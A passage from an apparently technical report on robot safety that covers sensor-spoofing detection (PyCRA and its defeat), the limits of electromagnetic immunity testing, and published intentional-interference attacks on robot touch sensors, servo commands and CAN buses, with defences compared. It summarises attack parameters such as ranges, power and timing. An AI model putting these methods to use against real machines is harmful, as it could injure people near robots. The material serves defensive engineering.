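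Shoukry and colleagues tested PyCRA on a magnetic sensor facing the toothed ring of a car wheel, with a second coil as the attacker. At 10,000 samples per second, the sensor could reliably detect attackers that needed at least 500 to 700 microseconds to stop. At 30,000 samples per second, this minimum fell to between 100 and 200 microseconds. The researchers also surveyed commercial coils and found that those powerful enough for the attack would need much longer than 200 microseconds to stop.

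PyCRA could also recover the true wheel speed by working out which frequency in the signal belonged to the attacker. Recovery required more information, and in most cases worked only if the attacker needed 10 to 15 milliseconds to stop.

The sensor can also resume at reduced strength, which makes it harder for the attacker to know when the silence has ended. The attacker then has to pick out a weak signal from the noise before transmitting again, and halving the strength quadruples the time this takes. An attacker who resumes too early reveals the attack, and the risk of doing so at least once grows with every silence. If the chance of a mistake is 1% each time, the chance of at least one in 100 silences is 63%.

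### A faster attacker

*Sampling Race* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016) showed that PyCRA can fail completely. The researchers added it to the optical sensor that counts drops in a medical infusion pump, then bypassed it with cheap electronics. A digital sensor checks the signal only at intervals, so it can't detect an attacker who stops between two samples. A summary of the paper by KAIST, the researchers' university, gives the attacker's delay as 2.8 microseconds. Even at 200,000 samples per second, a rate Shoukry and colleagues had said was within reach of good microcontrollers, samples are 5 microseconds apart, which is longer than that delay.

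Faster sampling would help only until attackers shortened their delay. In the wheel-sensor tests, reliable detection took roughly three to seven samples within the attacker's delay. At that ratio, a delay of 2.8 microseconds requires 1 to 2.5 million samples per second.

Shin and colleagues concluded that no effective, robust and general defence against spoofing of such sensors existed. Their conclusion is fair as a general claim, but their experiment used light, which a small diode can switch off within microseconds. A coil strong enough to mislead a wheel-speed sensor takes longer to switch off because it stores energy in its magnetic field. PyCRA may therefore still work for magnetic sensors, but it isn't safe to rely on it alone for optical ones. Four years later, Yan and colleagues, who include two members of the team that broke PyCRA, wrote that capable attackers may overcome random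 silences but that these silences make attacks much harder.

Some sensors can't use the method at all. Cameras, accelerometers and satellite receivers emit nothing that they could switch off.

Researchers at KAIST recommend combining different types of sensor and, where possible, enclosing the emitter, the receiver and the object they measure. A designer can enclose a wheel-speed sensor and its toothed ring, but not a lidar, which needs a clear view of the room. For exposed sensors, Yan and colleagues list some cheaper tests for traces of the attack itself. A microphone next to a gyroscope can pick up sound near the gyroscope's resonant frequency, and a simple circuit can detect when a signal has driven an amplifier to its limit.

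### False alarms

A robot that checks its sensors 100 times a second makes 8.6 million checks a day. If one check in a thousand gives a false alarm, the robot stops every ten seconds on average. To limit false stops to one in 30 days of continuous running, the false alarm rate must be no higher than 1 in 259 million. If the residual follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, this requires raising the threshold from 0.33 to 0.59 degrees, which lets an attacker shift the reading nearly twice as far without being detected. Large residuals are more common in practice than a normal distribution implies, since a worn gear or an unexpected load can produce them.

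Even a low false-alarm rate can make alarms hard to believe. If a detector raises one false alarm a month and detects one attack in ten years, 120 of its 121 alarms are false. Operators who bypass a gate switch because it slows them down will probably bypass the detector too.

Published detection rates may also be too high. GPS World reports that even in a laboratory, completely cancelling genuine satellite signals while broadcasting false ones is difficult. Whatever remains of the genuine signal makes the attack easier to detect, so a detector that does well in such a test may miss a more skilful attacker. Shoukry and colleagues avoided this problem in part of their testing by telling the simulated attacker about the silences in advance.

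On robots, the results also depend on which signal the attacker changes. Zhang and colleagues' measurements on the RAVEN II differed so much between altered torques and altered position commands that a single detection rate for a robot would be misleading.

An alarm also doesn't prove that anyone has attacked the robot. Feng and colleagues note that an attacker's laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure in a lidar. A robot arm should stop in either case, but the cause matters when someone has to decide whether to restart it, because a fault that disappears after a restart may have been caused by an attacker who has paused.

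## Why passing an electromagnetic immunity test does not show safety

Ordinary equipment can also cause faults that disappear after a restart. A welding machine, a motor drive or a walkie-talkie can accidentally put a false voltage on a sensor cable. Manufacturers therefore expose their electronics to radio waves, sparks and surges in a laboratory before selling them. These immunity tests find many weaknesses, but a robot that passes can still fail dangerously in a factory, because the tests cover only a small part of the conditions there.

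### How disturbances enter a robot's circuits

IEC 61000-6-7, the standard for safety equipment in industrial locations (IEC, 2014), calls each place where a disturbance can enter a "port". The enclosure is a port because fields pass through its gaps and static discharges strike its surface. The power, signal and earth cables are also ports.

| Source | What it does | Usual way in |
|---|---|---|
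| Radio transmitter | Its oscillating field induces voltages in wires | Cables, gaps in the enclosure |
| Motor drive | Switches high voltages thousands of times a second, and the sharp edges spread to neighbouring wires | Power and signal cables |
| Static discharge | Sends a very short current pulse into the metal that a charged person touches | Enclosure, buttons, connectors |
| Lightning | Causes a surge in long cables, even from some distance away | Power and long signal cables |

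A cable picks up radio waves best when its length is close to a quarter or half of the wavelength. At 75 MHz the wavelength is 4 metres, so a one-metre sensor cable makes a good antenna. In a field of 10 volts per metre, an unshielded cable of this length can pick up several volts, while the sensor's own signal may be a few thousandths of a volt.

A sensor circuit is far too slow to follow a 75 MHz oscillation, but distortion in its amplifier can still turn the oscillation into an offset, as happens with sound in a motion sensor. If the radio signal's strength rises and falls, so does the offset, and the controller reads this as a changing measurement.

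### What a radiated immunity test does

IEC 61000-4-3 is the usual test for immunity to radio waves. The current edition (IEC, 2020) specifies a shielded room with absorbent walls, where an antenna directs radio waves at the equipment, preferably from 3 metres away. The standard lists field strengths of 1, 3, 10 and 30 volts per metre, and the committees that write product standards choose the level.

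For comparison, a transmitter that radiates *P* watts equally in all directions produces a field of about

E = √(30P)/d

volts per metre at a distance of *d* metres. A 5-watt walkie-talkie produces about 3 volts per metre at 4 metres and 12 at one metre. An operator who leans over a controller with a radio in hand can therefore exceed the 10-volt test level. A separate standard, IEC 61000-4-39, covers transmitters very close to the equipment.

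The test starts at 80 MHz or above. The laboratory raises the frequency in steps of at most 1% and holds each frequency for at least half a second. It normally repeats this for every side of the equipment, with the field first vertical and then horizontal. Going from 80 to 800 MHz takes about 231 steps of 1%, so with four sides and the minimum time per step, the laboratory can cover that range in about 15 minutes, not counting setup.

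The laboratory also modulates the wave, which means varying its strength. In the standard pattern, the strength rises and falls smoothly between 0.2 and 1.8 times the set value, 1,000 times a second. This one pattern stands in for the many that real transmitters produce.

Immunity tests for ordinary products mainly check whether the equipment keeps working. IEC 61000-6-7 adds a criterion called "defined state" for safety functions. A light curtain may stop working during the test, as long as it ends up in a state its designers specified, such as with its outputs switched off.

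A robot's design tolerance is the range of conditions its manufacturer designed it for and tested. It covers certain frequencies, field strengths and modulations, usually at room temperature and with new parts. Passing the immunity test is good evidence within this range but weak evidence outside it. The IEC states that the test method can't determine effects exactly and is mainly meant to give repeatable results across laboratories.

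### The argument against relying on tests

Pissoort and Armstrong argue in *Why is the IEEE Developing a Standard on Managing Risks* that immunity testing alone can't show that a digital system is safe, however strong the test field.

They start from the British Health and Safety Executive's figure for tolerable risk, one death per million people per year. Interference is only one of many possible causes, so they allow it a tenth of that risk, or 0.1 deaths per million. Failures caused by interference are systematic, meaning that the same design in the same state always responds to the same disturbance in the same way. They therefore express the target as confidence in the design, which must be 1 − 0.0000001, or 99.99999%. For the most dangerous occupations, where the risk of death is around 1,000 per million per year, the same method gives 99.99%.

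People on the standards committees have reportedly said that the usual tests cover 80 to 95% of the disturbances typical of a day or week. That figure excludes rarer events such as lightning, and even 95% coverage is far below 99.99%.

The number of states a digital system can be in limits how thoroughly it can be tested. An engineer who tests an analogue amplifier at a few signal levels can usually estimate its behaviour in between. Software lacks this continuity, so it can handle one combination of inputs correctly and fail on the next. Pissoort and Armstrong consider a simple hypothetical system with four sensors, each digitised to 8 bits, and 16 on-off switches. They calculate how long a laboratory would need to try every combination of inputs at every frequency step, at 100 nanoseconds per combination.

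The often-quoted answer of 12 years is based on a miscount. Four 8-bit inputs and 16 switches make 48 bits, but the paper counts 41. Armstrong and Pissoort (2019), in *Why do we need new standards for EMI Functional Safety Risks?*, use the correct count. The table carries their corrected figures through to the last step.

| | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Input combinations | 2⁴¹ | 2⁴⁸ |
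| Time to try them all once | 2.3 days | 326 days |
| At 230 frequency steps (a tenfold range) | 1.5 years | about 207 years |
| From four sides, with two field directions | 12 years | about 1,650 years |

All this would test one new machine against one kind of disturbance. Parts also age, and operating conditions change. Pissoort and Armstrong cite a motor drive that its manufacturer had tested at 25 °C with a light load. At 40 °C, with a full load and a mains voltage 10% higher, it emitted ten times as much interference, which they attribute to its filter working less well. They also cite work by Michel Mardiguian showing that a radio field can make equipment much more sensitive to a second disturbance, such as a burst of voltage spikes. If ageing, unusual disturbances and combinations each needed only 50 extra rounds of tests, the laboratory would have to repeat the whole programme 150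 times.

### Which of these numbers are estimates

The one-tenth share for interference is a convention, and the 80 to 95% figure is hearsay. Pissoort and Armstrong themselves write that the figure depends on which committee member one asks.

Comparing 95% with 99.99999% is also misleading, because the first is a share of disturbances and the second is a person's chance of surviving the year. A disturbance outside the tested range kills someone only if it disrupts the safety function in a dangerous way while a person is within the robot's reach.

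Suppose a robot meets 1,000 disturbances a year and 50 of them are outside the tested range. If one in 1,000 of those disables the safety function, a person is within reach 1% of the time, and one such accident in ten is fatal, the risk is

50 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00005,

or 50 deaths per million per year. These inputs are invented, but they show where the difficulty lies. The result is 500 times the target, and reaching the target would require that only one in 500,000 of the untested disturbances disables the safety function. A laboratory can't establish such a figure for disturbances it hasn't tried.

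The calculation of test time assumes that every combination of inputs could respond differently to interference, but there is some evidence against this. IEC reports tests of eight digital devices, including an industrial controller and an Ethernet repeater, in fields of up to 30 volts per metre. All the failures involved the devices' analogue functions. If interference mostly enters through a sensor's amplifier, the positions of 16 unrelated switches hardly matter, and far fewer tests would be enough. However, eight devices are a small sample, and a short test could easily miss a digital fault that occurs only in a rare state.

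The totals are also very sensitive to the assumptions. Armstrong and Pissoort's 2019 article gives 5,000 years for a fuller test plan, even with a tenth of the states and tests a hundred times as fast. But the radiated and cable tests it lists add up to about 5,000 years without those savings, and about 5 years with them. Five years is still too long for a manufacturer, but it makes the argument much weaker.

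The conclusion doesn't depend on any of these totals. In IEC 61000-6-7, the IEC notes that no practical amount of testing alone can demonstrate safety, and that the standard's test levels leave out extreme cases of very low probability. According to Interference Technology's *What is Functional Safety?*, Armstrong represented Britain on the team for that standard, so this support isn't fully independent.

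### Passing at 100 volts per metre, failing at 0.01

Pissoort and Armstrong's most striking evidence comes from two products that one of them had worked with. Both products passed in fields of 100 volts per metre with the standard 1,000 Hz modulation, but failed at 10 millivolts per metre, a field 10,000 times weaker, when the modulation matched the operating frequency of one of their circuits.

Both products used sensors powered by alternating current. Such a sensor usually has a circuit that picks out signals at the supply's frequency and rejects the rest. This makes the sensor very resistant to most interference, including the standard test signal. But if a radio wave's strength varies at the supply's frequency, the amplifier's distortion produces a false signal at that frequency, and the circuit accepts it as a measurement.

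The engineers found the problem by accident. A customer required a test with abrupt on-off modulation, which contains many higher frequencies as well as the basic 1,000 Hz, and one of these was close to the sensitive frequency. With the usual smooth modulation, both products would have passed the test and gone on sale.

These are two anecdotes about unnamed products, so they don't show how common the weakness is. IEC's own comparison seems to conflict with them. IEC compared smooth modulation with imitations of mobile and cordless phone signals on items such as a hearing aid, a television and a modem, and concluded that smooth modulation was the most severe where there were significant differences. However, IEC did not adjust the modulation to a circuit's working frequency in that comparison, and it lists "may miss some failure mechanisms" among the method's disadvantages. A newer standard,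 IEC 61000-4-41 (IEC, 2024), adds tests with broadband signals, which cover many frequencies at once. This widens the tested range, but testers still have to choose particular signals.

Equipment may also be sensitive only within a narrow band of radio frequencies. The In Compliance Magazine article *Will 4% Steps Find Radiated Susceptibilities?* notes that the band can lie anywhere in the tested range, so a laboratory that uses larger frequency steps to save time may miss it.

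### How one disturbance upsets both channels

Identical channels, like identical sensors, tend to fail together. Two circuit boards of the same design in one cabinet, with cables in the same duct and a shared power supply, receive nearly the same disturbance at the same moment. *System-level hardware-based design techniques for EM Resilience*, a doctoral thesis from KU Leuven (2020), points out that their errors can be so similar that the circuit comparing their outputs detects no difference.

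*A System's Perspective on the Use of EMI Detection and Correction Methods* (Pavithrakrishnan, Tirmizi and colleagues) analyzes three lines that carry the same bit to a majority voter. Suppose 1 means "run" and 0 means "stop", and the safety controller sends "stop".

| Effect of the disturbance | Bits received | Voter's output | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 000 | Stop | No |
| Forces one line to 1 | 100 | Stop | Yes |
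| Forces two lines to 1 | 110 | Run | Yes |
| Forces all three lines to 1 | 111 | Run | No |

If the robot stops at every warning, only the last row is dangerous. It is also the most likely result of a strong disturbance on three identical lines running side by side. If the controller had sent "run", the same disturbance would have produced the right output by luck. Pavithrakrishnan and colleagues therefore want designers evaluating a voter to count such results as failures, because the disturbance determined the output and the next "stop" would be lost.

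A simple remedy for a pair of lines is to invert one of them, so that "run" is 1 and 0 while "stop" is 0 and 1. A disturbance that forces both lines to 1 then produces an invalid combination, and the robot stops. Inversion fails if the disturbance pushes the two lines in opposite directions, which can happen when the wave reaches them at different points in its cycle.

Designers can also run the lines in different directions, use different data rates, or send the copies at different times. *Effectiveness of time diversity to obtain EMI-diverse redundant systems* (Lannoo, Van Waes and colleagues, 2018) examines the last method. When the copies are sent at different times, a short spike damages only one, but a continuous radio wave can still affect them all. The KU Leuven thesis found that varying the direction, timing or data rate made the channels respond differently. Its results come from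 simulations of simplified circuits, so they are better for comparing methods than for predicting how often a real robot would fail.

### Heavy shielding or error detection

The armed forces have traditionally put critical electronics in a rugged metal enclosure with filters on every cable, surge protection and backup power. Armstrong calls this the "Big Grey Box". Designers who use it don't need to know which software states are sensitive, because hardly any disturbance reaches the circuits.

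The box has to shield very well, though. Shielding that weakens a field 10,000 times would reduce 100 volts per metre to 10 millivolts per metre, the level at which the two products failed. The box also has to keep shielding that well for decades, despite corroded seals, broken earth wires and doors left open. A factory robot's controller can go in such a box, but the arm's joint sensors and moving cables would need the same protection, which adds weight and stiffness where they hinder a robot most.

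The alternative is to accept that interference will sometimes get in and make sure the robot notices. Armstrong, in *Managing Risks Due to EMI Needs More Than Immunity Testing*, points out that interference can harm a digital system only by corrupting its signals, data or power. Functional safety engineers already have methods for detecting all of these:

- **Diverse channels** measure or calculate the same thing in different ways, and the robot stops if they disagree.
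- **Error-detecting codes** add check bits to data. A random corruption passes a 3-bit check about one time in eight, but a 32-bit check only once in about four billion.
- **Independent power supplies** keep one surge from disabling both channels, and monitors stop the robot if a voltage leaves its permitted range.
- **Self-tests** feed known values through the circuits while the robot is running and check the results.

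Optical fibres help both approaches because glass doesn't pick up voltages, although the electronics at each end still do. Codes and cryptography can't help if a reading was already false when the converter digitised it, so a design also needs diverse sensors.

Pissoort and Armstrong's objection to testing also applies to this approach, because nobody can test the error detection against every disturbance in every state. The designer still has less to prove, since the robot only has to detect that something is wrong and stop, rather than work correctly under every disturbance. Machines without a simple safe state, such as drones in flight, benefit less and need a backup that the disturbance doesn't affect.

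Ordinary immunity tests remain necessary even with excellent error detection. A robot that stops whenever someone uses a radio nearby is safe but annoying, and Armstrong expects its owner to disable the safety system. He recommends ordinary shielding and filtering for everyday disturbances, and error detection for the rare ones that get through.

### Current standards

The European directive on electromagnetic compatibility doesn't cover functional safety, so meeting it proves little about a robot's safety functions. The machine-safety standards ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 require designers to consider the electromagnetic environment. But according to IEEE, the international engineering association, they don't explain how to design a system that copes with it. Other standards provide some of this guidance.

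| Standard | Current edition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61000-1-2 | 2016 | Method for achieving functional safety despite disturbances, from specification to testing |
| IEC 61000-6-7 | 2014 | Immunity tests for safety equipment in industry |
| IEEE 1848 | 2020 | Design techniques for detecting and surviving interference |
| IEEE P1848.1 | In development | Version of IEEE 1848 for machinery |

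Both IEC documents are first editions that IEC had promised to leave unchanged until 2026, so revisions may follow. IEC 61000-1-2 has an annex on design techniques, and *An Overview of IEEE Std 1848-2020* (Pissoort and Armstrong, 2023) describes the IEEE standard as further guidance on applying them. *EMC Risk Management* (In Compliance Magazine) adds that the IEEE standard contains thorough checklists and is due for renewal in 2030.

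The machinery version would matter most to robot builders, but IEEE approved the project in September 2023 and hasn't yet published a standard. The project's official description, *Standard for Techniques & Measures to Manage Functional Safety and Other Risks*, excludes medical machines such as surgical robots. Builders of factory robots can use the general standard in the meantime. Pissoort and Armstrong write that its techniques can also reduce security risks, although an attacker can look for a disturbance that the error detection misses.

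## Deliberate electromagnetic interference with sensors and motor signals

An attacker can buy the same sensor the robot uses and experiment on it for months, searching more thoroughly than a test laboratory can for electromagnetic interference that disrupts it. The attacker needs to find only one frequency that works. Security researchers have used such interference on robot hands, servo motors and data cables to make touch sensors output false force readings and to change motor commands after the controller had sent them.

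### How a radio wave becomes a steady false reading

Even a wire much shorter than a quarter of the wavelength can act as an antenna. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *GhostTac*, a study of touch sensors in robot hands, that a wire picks up radio waves well when its length is between a fiftieth and a half of the wavelength. Leads of a few centimetres are long enough for many common radio signals.

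Unless the transmitter is right beside the wire, the received power is roughly

P(received) = P(sent) · G₁ · G₂ · (λ/4πD)².

Here λ is the wavelength, *D* is the distance, and G₁ and G₂ describe how well the transmitting antenna and the wire concentrate energy in each other's direction. Doubling the distance cuts the received power to a quarter.

The sensor's amplifier then turns the wave into a steady offset, as it does with a fast vibration in a motion sensor. If the wave induces a voltage *v* = V cos(2πft) in the wire, the distorting amplifier from the earlier example adds

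0.1v² = 0.05V² + 0.05V² cos(4πft).

The first term is the offset. The amplifier's slower stages suppress the second term and the original wave, leaving the offset. Engineers call this effect rectification.

The false reading is proportional to the received power, because both are proportional to V². Wang and colleagues confirmed this on a robot hand, where the false weight reading rose roughly in proportion to the transmitted power until the sensor stopped working. They could make a force appear larger or smaller by changing the frequency. When they tested a common amplifier chip on its own, the radio signal remaining at its output was weaker than the noise, so software would not have detected it.

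Interference can also produce an offset at the input of the analogue-to-digital converter, where protective diodes cut off voltages outside the permitted range. If the sensor's own signal is close to zero, the diodes remove the negative half of the interfering wave, leaving an average voltage of V/π, where V is the wave's peak voltage. *Electromagnetic Sensor and Actuator Attacks on Power Converters for Electric Vehicles* (Dayanıklı, Hatch and colleagues, 2020) reports an attack that raised a voltage reading from 21 to 42 volts this way, using less than a watt and a magnetic ring around the sensor cable. The offset is harder to suppress by shielding because it grows with the wave's voltage rather than its power.

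### What 20 decibels of shielding achieve

Every 10 decibels (dB) of shielding cut the received power to a tenth, so 20 dB cut it to a hundredth. The voltage falls only to a tenth, because power depends on its square. The table shows the effect on an invented false force of 400 grams. (Touch sensors often report force as the weight that would press equally hard.)

| Shielding | Received power | False force from the amplifier | False force from clipping at the converter |
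|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 400 g | 400 g |
| 20 dB | 1/100 | 4 g | 40 g |
| 40 dB | 1/10,000 | 0.04 g | 4 g |

An attacker can overcome 20 dB of shielding by transmitting a hundred times as much power or by moving to about a tenth of the distance. *Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks* (Jiang, Long and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 80 papers, therefore rates shielding as a weak defence against a determined attacker. That seems a little harsh for robots. A hundredfold increase turns a 10-watt transmitter into a 1-kilowatt one, which is hard to hide in a bag, and a factory fence can keep an attacker from getting that close. Getting close is much easier in a hospital corridor.

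### GhostTac: false touch in a robot hand

A typical touch sensor is a thin grid of electrodes on a robot's finger or palm. Pressure changes the electrical resistance at the points where electrodes cross. The electronics apply a voltage, called the excitation, to one row at a time and measure the response in every column. The hand uses these measurements to hold an object firmly without crushing it.

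In a study published in August 2026, Wang and colleagues tested 15 touch sensors from 8 manufacturers, ten of them separate modules and five built into two robot hands. They could raise and lower the readings of all 15, and they made 13 stop working. Nine of these stopped in all ten attempts, and the other four stopped in six to nine of the ten.

The false forces varied widely between modules. On one, the interference added an average of 4.8 kilograms at each of 36 points, a total of 173 kilograms that even a crude plausibility check would reject. On another, it could lower the readings by an average of only 3 grams per point. Wang and colleagues counted any change larger than the sensor's noise as a success, so the 15 successes include small effects as well as dangerous ones.

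The sensors that stopped did so in different ways. One module sent garbled data and recovered after a software restart. One hand briefly reported 65,535 grams, then zero, and stayed at zero after the interference ended until someone switched its power off and on. A controller that reads zero as "no contact" could keep closing the fingers, so it needs to treat a sudden drop to zero as a fault.

The researchers mounted one of the hands on a robot arm and programmed it to keep the measured force within set limits. When they falsely lowered the readings, the hand squeezed harder and deformed a paper cup and a silicone model of a human hand. When they falsely raised the readings, it loosened its grip and dropped glass bottles and an intravenous infusion device. Both attacks worked in all ten trials. In further tests, the team prevented the robot from detecting a real slip, made it detect a nonexistent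 one, and caused a program to misidentify four materials by touch.

The team did most of the work at close range. With a compact antenna, they could stop a sensor from working at up to 40 centimetres. With a high-gain antenna, they made the hand squeeze a plastic bottle from 3 metres away, and the attack also worked through a window, a wooden door and a wall.

At 3 metres, the interference changed the reading by 426 grams per point. Between 6 and 10 points touched the bottle, so the total error was 2.6 to 4.3 kilograms, more than the roughly 2.2 kilograms needed to visibly squeeze the bottle. If the error stayed proportional to power, even a modest 20 dB of shielding would have cut the total to 26 to 43 grams and prevented the squeeze. However, shielding is difficult to fit over a surface that has to feel light touches, and Wang and colleagues consider it effective but often impractical.

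They also report that they could move a false contact along only one direction of the grid, so a robot might recognise an attack by a contact pattern that no real object would produce. The effect weakens when the antenna is badly aligned or the hand moves quickly. They tested only resistive and capacitive sensors, not those that use a camera to measure how a soft fingertip deforms.

The hand in the grasping trials also relied on touch alone. Wang and colleagues accept that comparing touch with vision or joint position may make a robot harder to fool, except in tasks where the object is hidden from the camera. A simple limit on the current in the finger motors would have capped the grip force regardless of the touch sensor's reading.

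### How far the evidence reaches

Jiang and colleagues separate attacks that disrupt a device from attacks that control it. Disruption is fairly easy because a continuous radio wave is often enough, and the attacker doesn't have to know when the device takes its measurements. Controlling a device usually requires precise timing and an identical device to practise on. In almost all the controlling attacks in the review, the researchers could also watch the target's output while they adjusted their signal. An attacker in a hospital corridor can't normally do that, although a robot hand that visibly tightens gives some feedback.

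Most of the published attacks needed physical access or a position close to the target, but a few reached more than 6 metres. Jiang and colleagues, whose review covers papers up to August 2025, found little verification of researchers' common assumption that stronger amplifiers and better antennas would extend the range. GhostTac's 3-metre range supports the assumption, but only for one robot hand. Studies use such different equipment that their distances are nearly impossible to compare. A designer could reasonably plan for an attacker 3 metres away, but shouldn't treat that distance as the maximum.

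There is much less evidence on defences. More than 70 attack papers have appeared since 2013, and most of them recommend shielding, filters or better wiring in a few closing sentences without testing them. The review lists one dedicated defence study that covers shielding, differential wiring and optical links, and none that covers filters or varied measurement times.

Jiang and colleagues also argue that poor electromagnetic compatibility work by manufacturers is not the only reason these attacks succeed. Manufacturers design for accidental interference, and they balance protection against cost, size and weight.

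### Changing a motor command on its way to the motor

Many small motors receive commands through pulse width modulation (PWM). The controller switches a voltage on and off, and the length of each pulse carries the command. A typical servo, a small motor that turns to a commanded angle, moves fully left for a pulse of 1 millisecond, to the centre for 1.5 milliseconds and fully right for 2 milliseconds. For an ordinary direct-current motor, the share of time the voltage is on sets the speed.

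The length of a pulse sets a servo's angle, so interference that shortens the pulse changes the command. In Dayanıklı's doctoral dissertation, *Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Cyber–Physical Systems* (2021), a servo receives 2-millisecond pulses, which command it to turn fully to one side. A magnetic ring around its cable induces a brief voltage drop 1.5 milliseconds into each pulse. The servo registers the drop as the end of the pulse and turns to the centre. The controller's software may not detect the error, because it has calculated, checked and sent the correct angle, and many servos don't report their position back.

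This version needed a ring around the cable and exact timing. In *Physical-Layer Attacks Against Pulse Width Modulation-Controlled Actuators*, Dayanıklı, Sinha and colleagues (2022) avoided both requirements by using radio signals that the motor cable picks up especially well. They could block every actuator they tested but steer only certain servos from two manufacturers. In wired tests described in the dissertation, the direct-current motors stopped turning and did not recover.

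In the dissertation's indoor tests, the team blocked a servo on a drone's wing from 50 centimetres and steered it from 25. For the flight tests, they mounted the transmitter on the drone, with the antenna 15 centimetres from the fuselage. They locked or turned a control surface and changed the drone's course. The flights show how serious the consequences can be, but they provide little evidence about range. Dayanıklı estimates that the power needed rises steeply beyond 2 metres.

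Interfering with a motor command takes more power than falsifying a sensor reading. A few hundred millivolts can be enough to change a reading, whereas a command wire may carry 5 volts, and inducing ten times the voltage takes a hundred times the power. But Dayanıklı points out that the controller can't correct a false command, because nothing between the point of attack and the motor can reject it. If the controller detects that the servo has moved the wrong way and sends a new command, the interference alters that one too.

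The joints of industrial arms are harder to steer. Their motors usually have three windings that need current in a precise sequence, which the drive supplies using power transistors. Dayanıklı, Hatch and colleagues showed on a vehicle charger that strong interference can switch such transistors on. Random switching is more likely to short-circuit and destroy a drive than to move an arm along a chosen path, but losing a drive can still be dangerous if the arm lacks good brakes.

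### Detecting interference on the actuator wire

A motor can't check whether a command is genuine. *Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Actuator Systems* (Zhang and Rasmussen, 2022) therefore has the controller monitor the wire by sending two identical copies of the command, one to the motor's electronics and one along a reference wire used only for comparison. An amplifier enlarges the difference between the two copies, and its output is close to zero when there is no interference.

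The wires have to pick up interference differently, or the subtraction would cancel it. The designer can make one wire longer or shield the other. If the reference wire picks up interference *K* times more weakly, the circuit raises an alarm when

G · (P · (K − 1)/K + n) ≥ ε.

*P* stands for the strength of the interference, *n* for the noise, *G* for the amplification and ε for the alarm threshold. With *K* = 1, the first term is zero and the circuit can't detect anything. With *K* = 2, half of the interference shows up in the difference, and with *K* = 10, 90% does. Making the wires more different than that adds little.

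Interference too fast for the amplifier to follow still triggers the alarm, because the amplifier rectifies the radio waves into a steady offset. The same effect makes the attack possible. A simple comparator circuit alerts the controller, so the controller doesn't need to measure quickly or analyse the signal.

Zhang and Rasmussen tested the method on the electronics of a loudspeaker and a motor.

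| System | How the interference entered | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Loudspeaker | Through a wired connection | 240 of 240 |
| Loudspeaker | By radio | 389 of 400 |
| Motor | By radio | 210 of 210 |

The 11 missed attacks were so weak that they hardly affected the sound. There were no false alarms, but the tests took place in a laboratory. In a factory, interference from drives and welding machines could easily exceed the motor's threshold of 0.17 millivolts and cause false alarms. A higher threshold would avoid them but miss more attacks.

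The test setup also made attacks easier to detect. The researchers used a signal generator in place of the controller and put a loop in the command wire so that it would pick up much more interference than the reference wire. They did not test the cable between the drive and the motor. They estimate that an attack there would need at least 45 times as much power, because that cable carries about 4.5 watts in their example and the command wire only 0.1 watts.

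Zhang and Rasmussen prove that a designer can always choose *K*, *G* and ε to detect any interference above a chosen strength. The proof treats *K* as a fixed number, but real wires respond differently at different frequencies. Two wires might pick up nearly the same signal at some frequency, so a designer would have to measure *K* over the whole range. The method also assumes that the attacker can't touch the wires and that interference below some strength is harmless. It doesn't detect malware that changes the command inside the controller, because both copies would contain the same false value.

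The robot still has to stop after an alarm, because the alarm doesn't restore the correct command. The stop signal should take a path that the same interference can't block, such as the drive's safe torque off input.

### Comparing the protections

Jiang and colleagues rate a defence as low in robustness if more transmitter power defeats it, moderate if the attacker also needs more knowledge or better control of the signal, and high if it removes the point of attack. Few tests support these ratings, so they are mostly informed judgement.

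| Protection | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding | Low | More power or a shorter distance makes up for it |
| Filtering | Low | Some frequencies get past the filter, and wires behind it still pick up signals |
| Differential wiring | Moderate | The receiver stops rejecting interference at high frequencies |
| Optical link | High | The electronics at each end remain exposed |
| Randomised timing | Moderate | A steady offset needs no timing |

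A low-pass filter has to sit in front of the amplifier, where the interference is still at a high frequency. The filter may work less well in practice than in theory because real components have small stray capacitances and inductances that can let very high frequencies through. A few millimetres of wire between the filter and the amplifier can also act as an antenna. No filter can block interference at the frequencies the sensor or motor normally uses without also blocking the real signal.

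**Differential wiring** sends a signal and an inverted copy along two wires, and the receiver subtracts one from the other. If the wires carry 3.5 and 1.5 volts and interference adds 1 volt to both, the difference is still 2 volts. USB, Ethernet and the CAN bus (a common data link in vehicles and machines) use differential wiring. Within its normal frequency range, a receiver typically weakens interference common to both wires by more than 70 dB, or about 3,000 times in voltage.

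Zhang and Rasmussen (2022), in *Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Differential Signaling*, showed that differential signaling's protection against interference weakens at higher frequencies, because the two halves of a receiver never match perfectly and its transistors distort the signal. All five receiver chips they tested let the interference through. They also injected a complete false message into a CAN bus, using an antenna 5 centimetres above a twisted pair of wires. Only 3 of every 1,000 attempts succeeded, but 1,000 attempts took two seconds.

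The success rate was low because the attacker had to force 29 bits to the right value. The idle bus made this easier, since the researchers knew the state of the wires in advance. The forged message had a correct check value, so the receiver accepted it. A cryptographic code that the attacker can't calculate would have exposed the forgery, but it wouldn't stop interference from garbling genuine messages. A robot that relies on those messages has to stop when they fail to arrive.

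An **optical link** replaces the wire with glass fibre. Dayanıklı recommends it for motor commands and used it in the flight tests, where fibres carried the control signals to the attack transmitter so that the transmitter's interference couldn't disturb them. The main drawback is the cost of redesign. Fibre also does little for a touch sensor, because the electrodes pick up the interference before the signal can be converted into light.

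**Randomised timing** means scanning the rows of a touch sensor at unpredictable moments, so that an attacker can't aim at a particular spot. Wang and colleagues recommend it, and it should make false slips and false contact patterns harder to produce. It probably would not have protected the paper cup, because those attacks shifted readings over a broad area and needed little targeting. Jiang and colleagues add that an attacker may be able to synchronise with a sequence that only appears random.

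Randomising the strength of the excitation looks more promising against a steady offset. In a resistive sensor, the real signal is proportional to the excitation voltage, while an offset from interference stays the same. Suppose the sensor reads 300 grams at full voltage and 200 grams at half voltage, without rescaling for the lower voltage. The 100-gram drop is half the real signal, so the real force is 200 grams and interference adds the other 100. The calculation fails if the interference changes between the two measurements, and an attacker who can detect the excitation from its radio emissions could deliberately change the interference. Wang and colleagues suggest randomising the excitation waveform but report no test of it.

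## Rewritten firmware, signed code and attestation

A change to the firmware of a controller, drive or sensor remains after the attacker has left, unlike interference, which usually stops affecting a robot when the attacker switches off the transmitter. The altered firmware can also affect every check the device performs.

### Limits, calibration and displays

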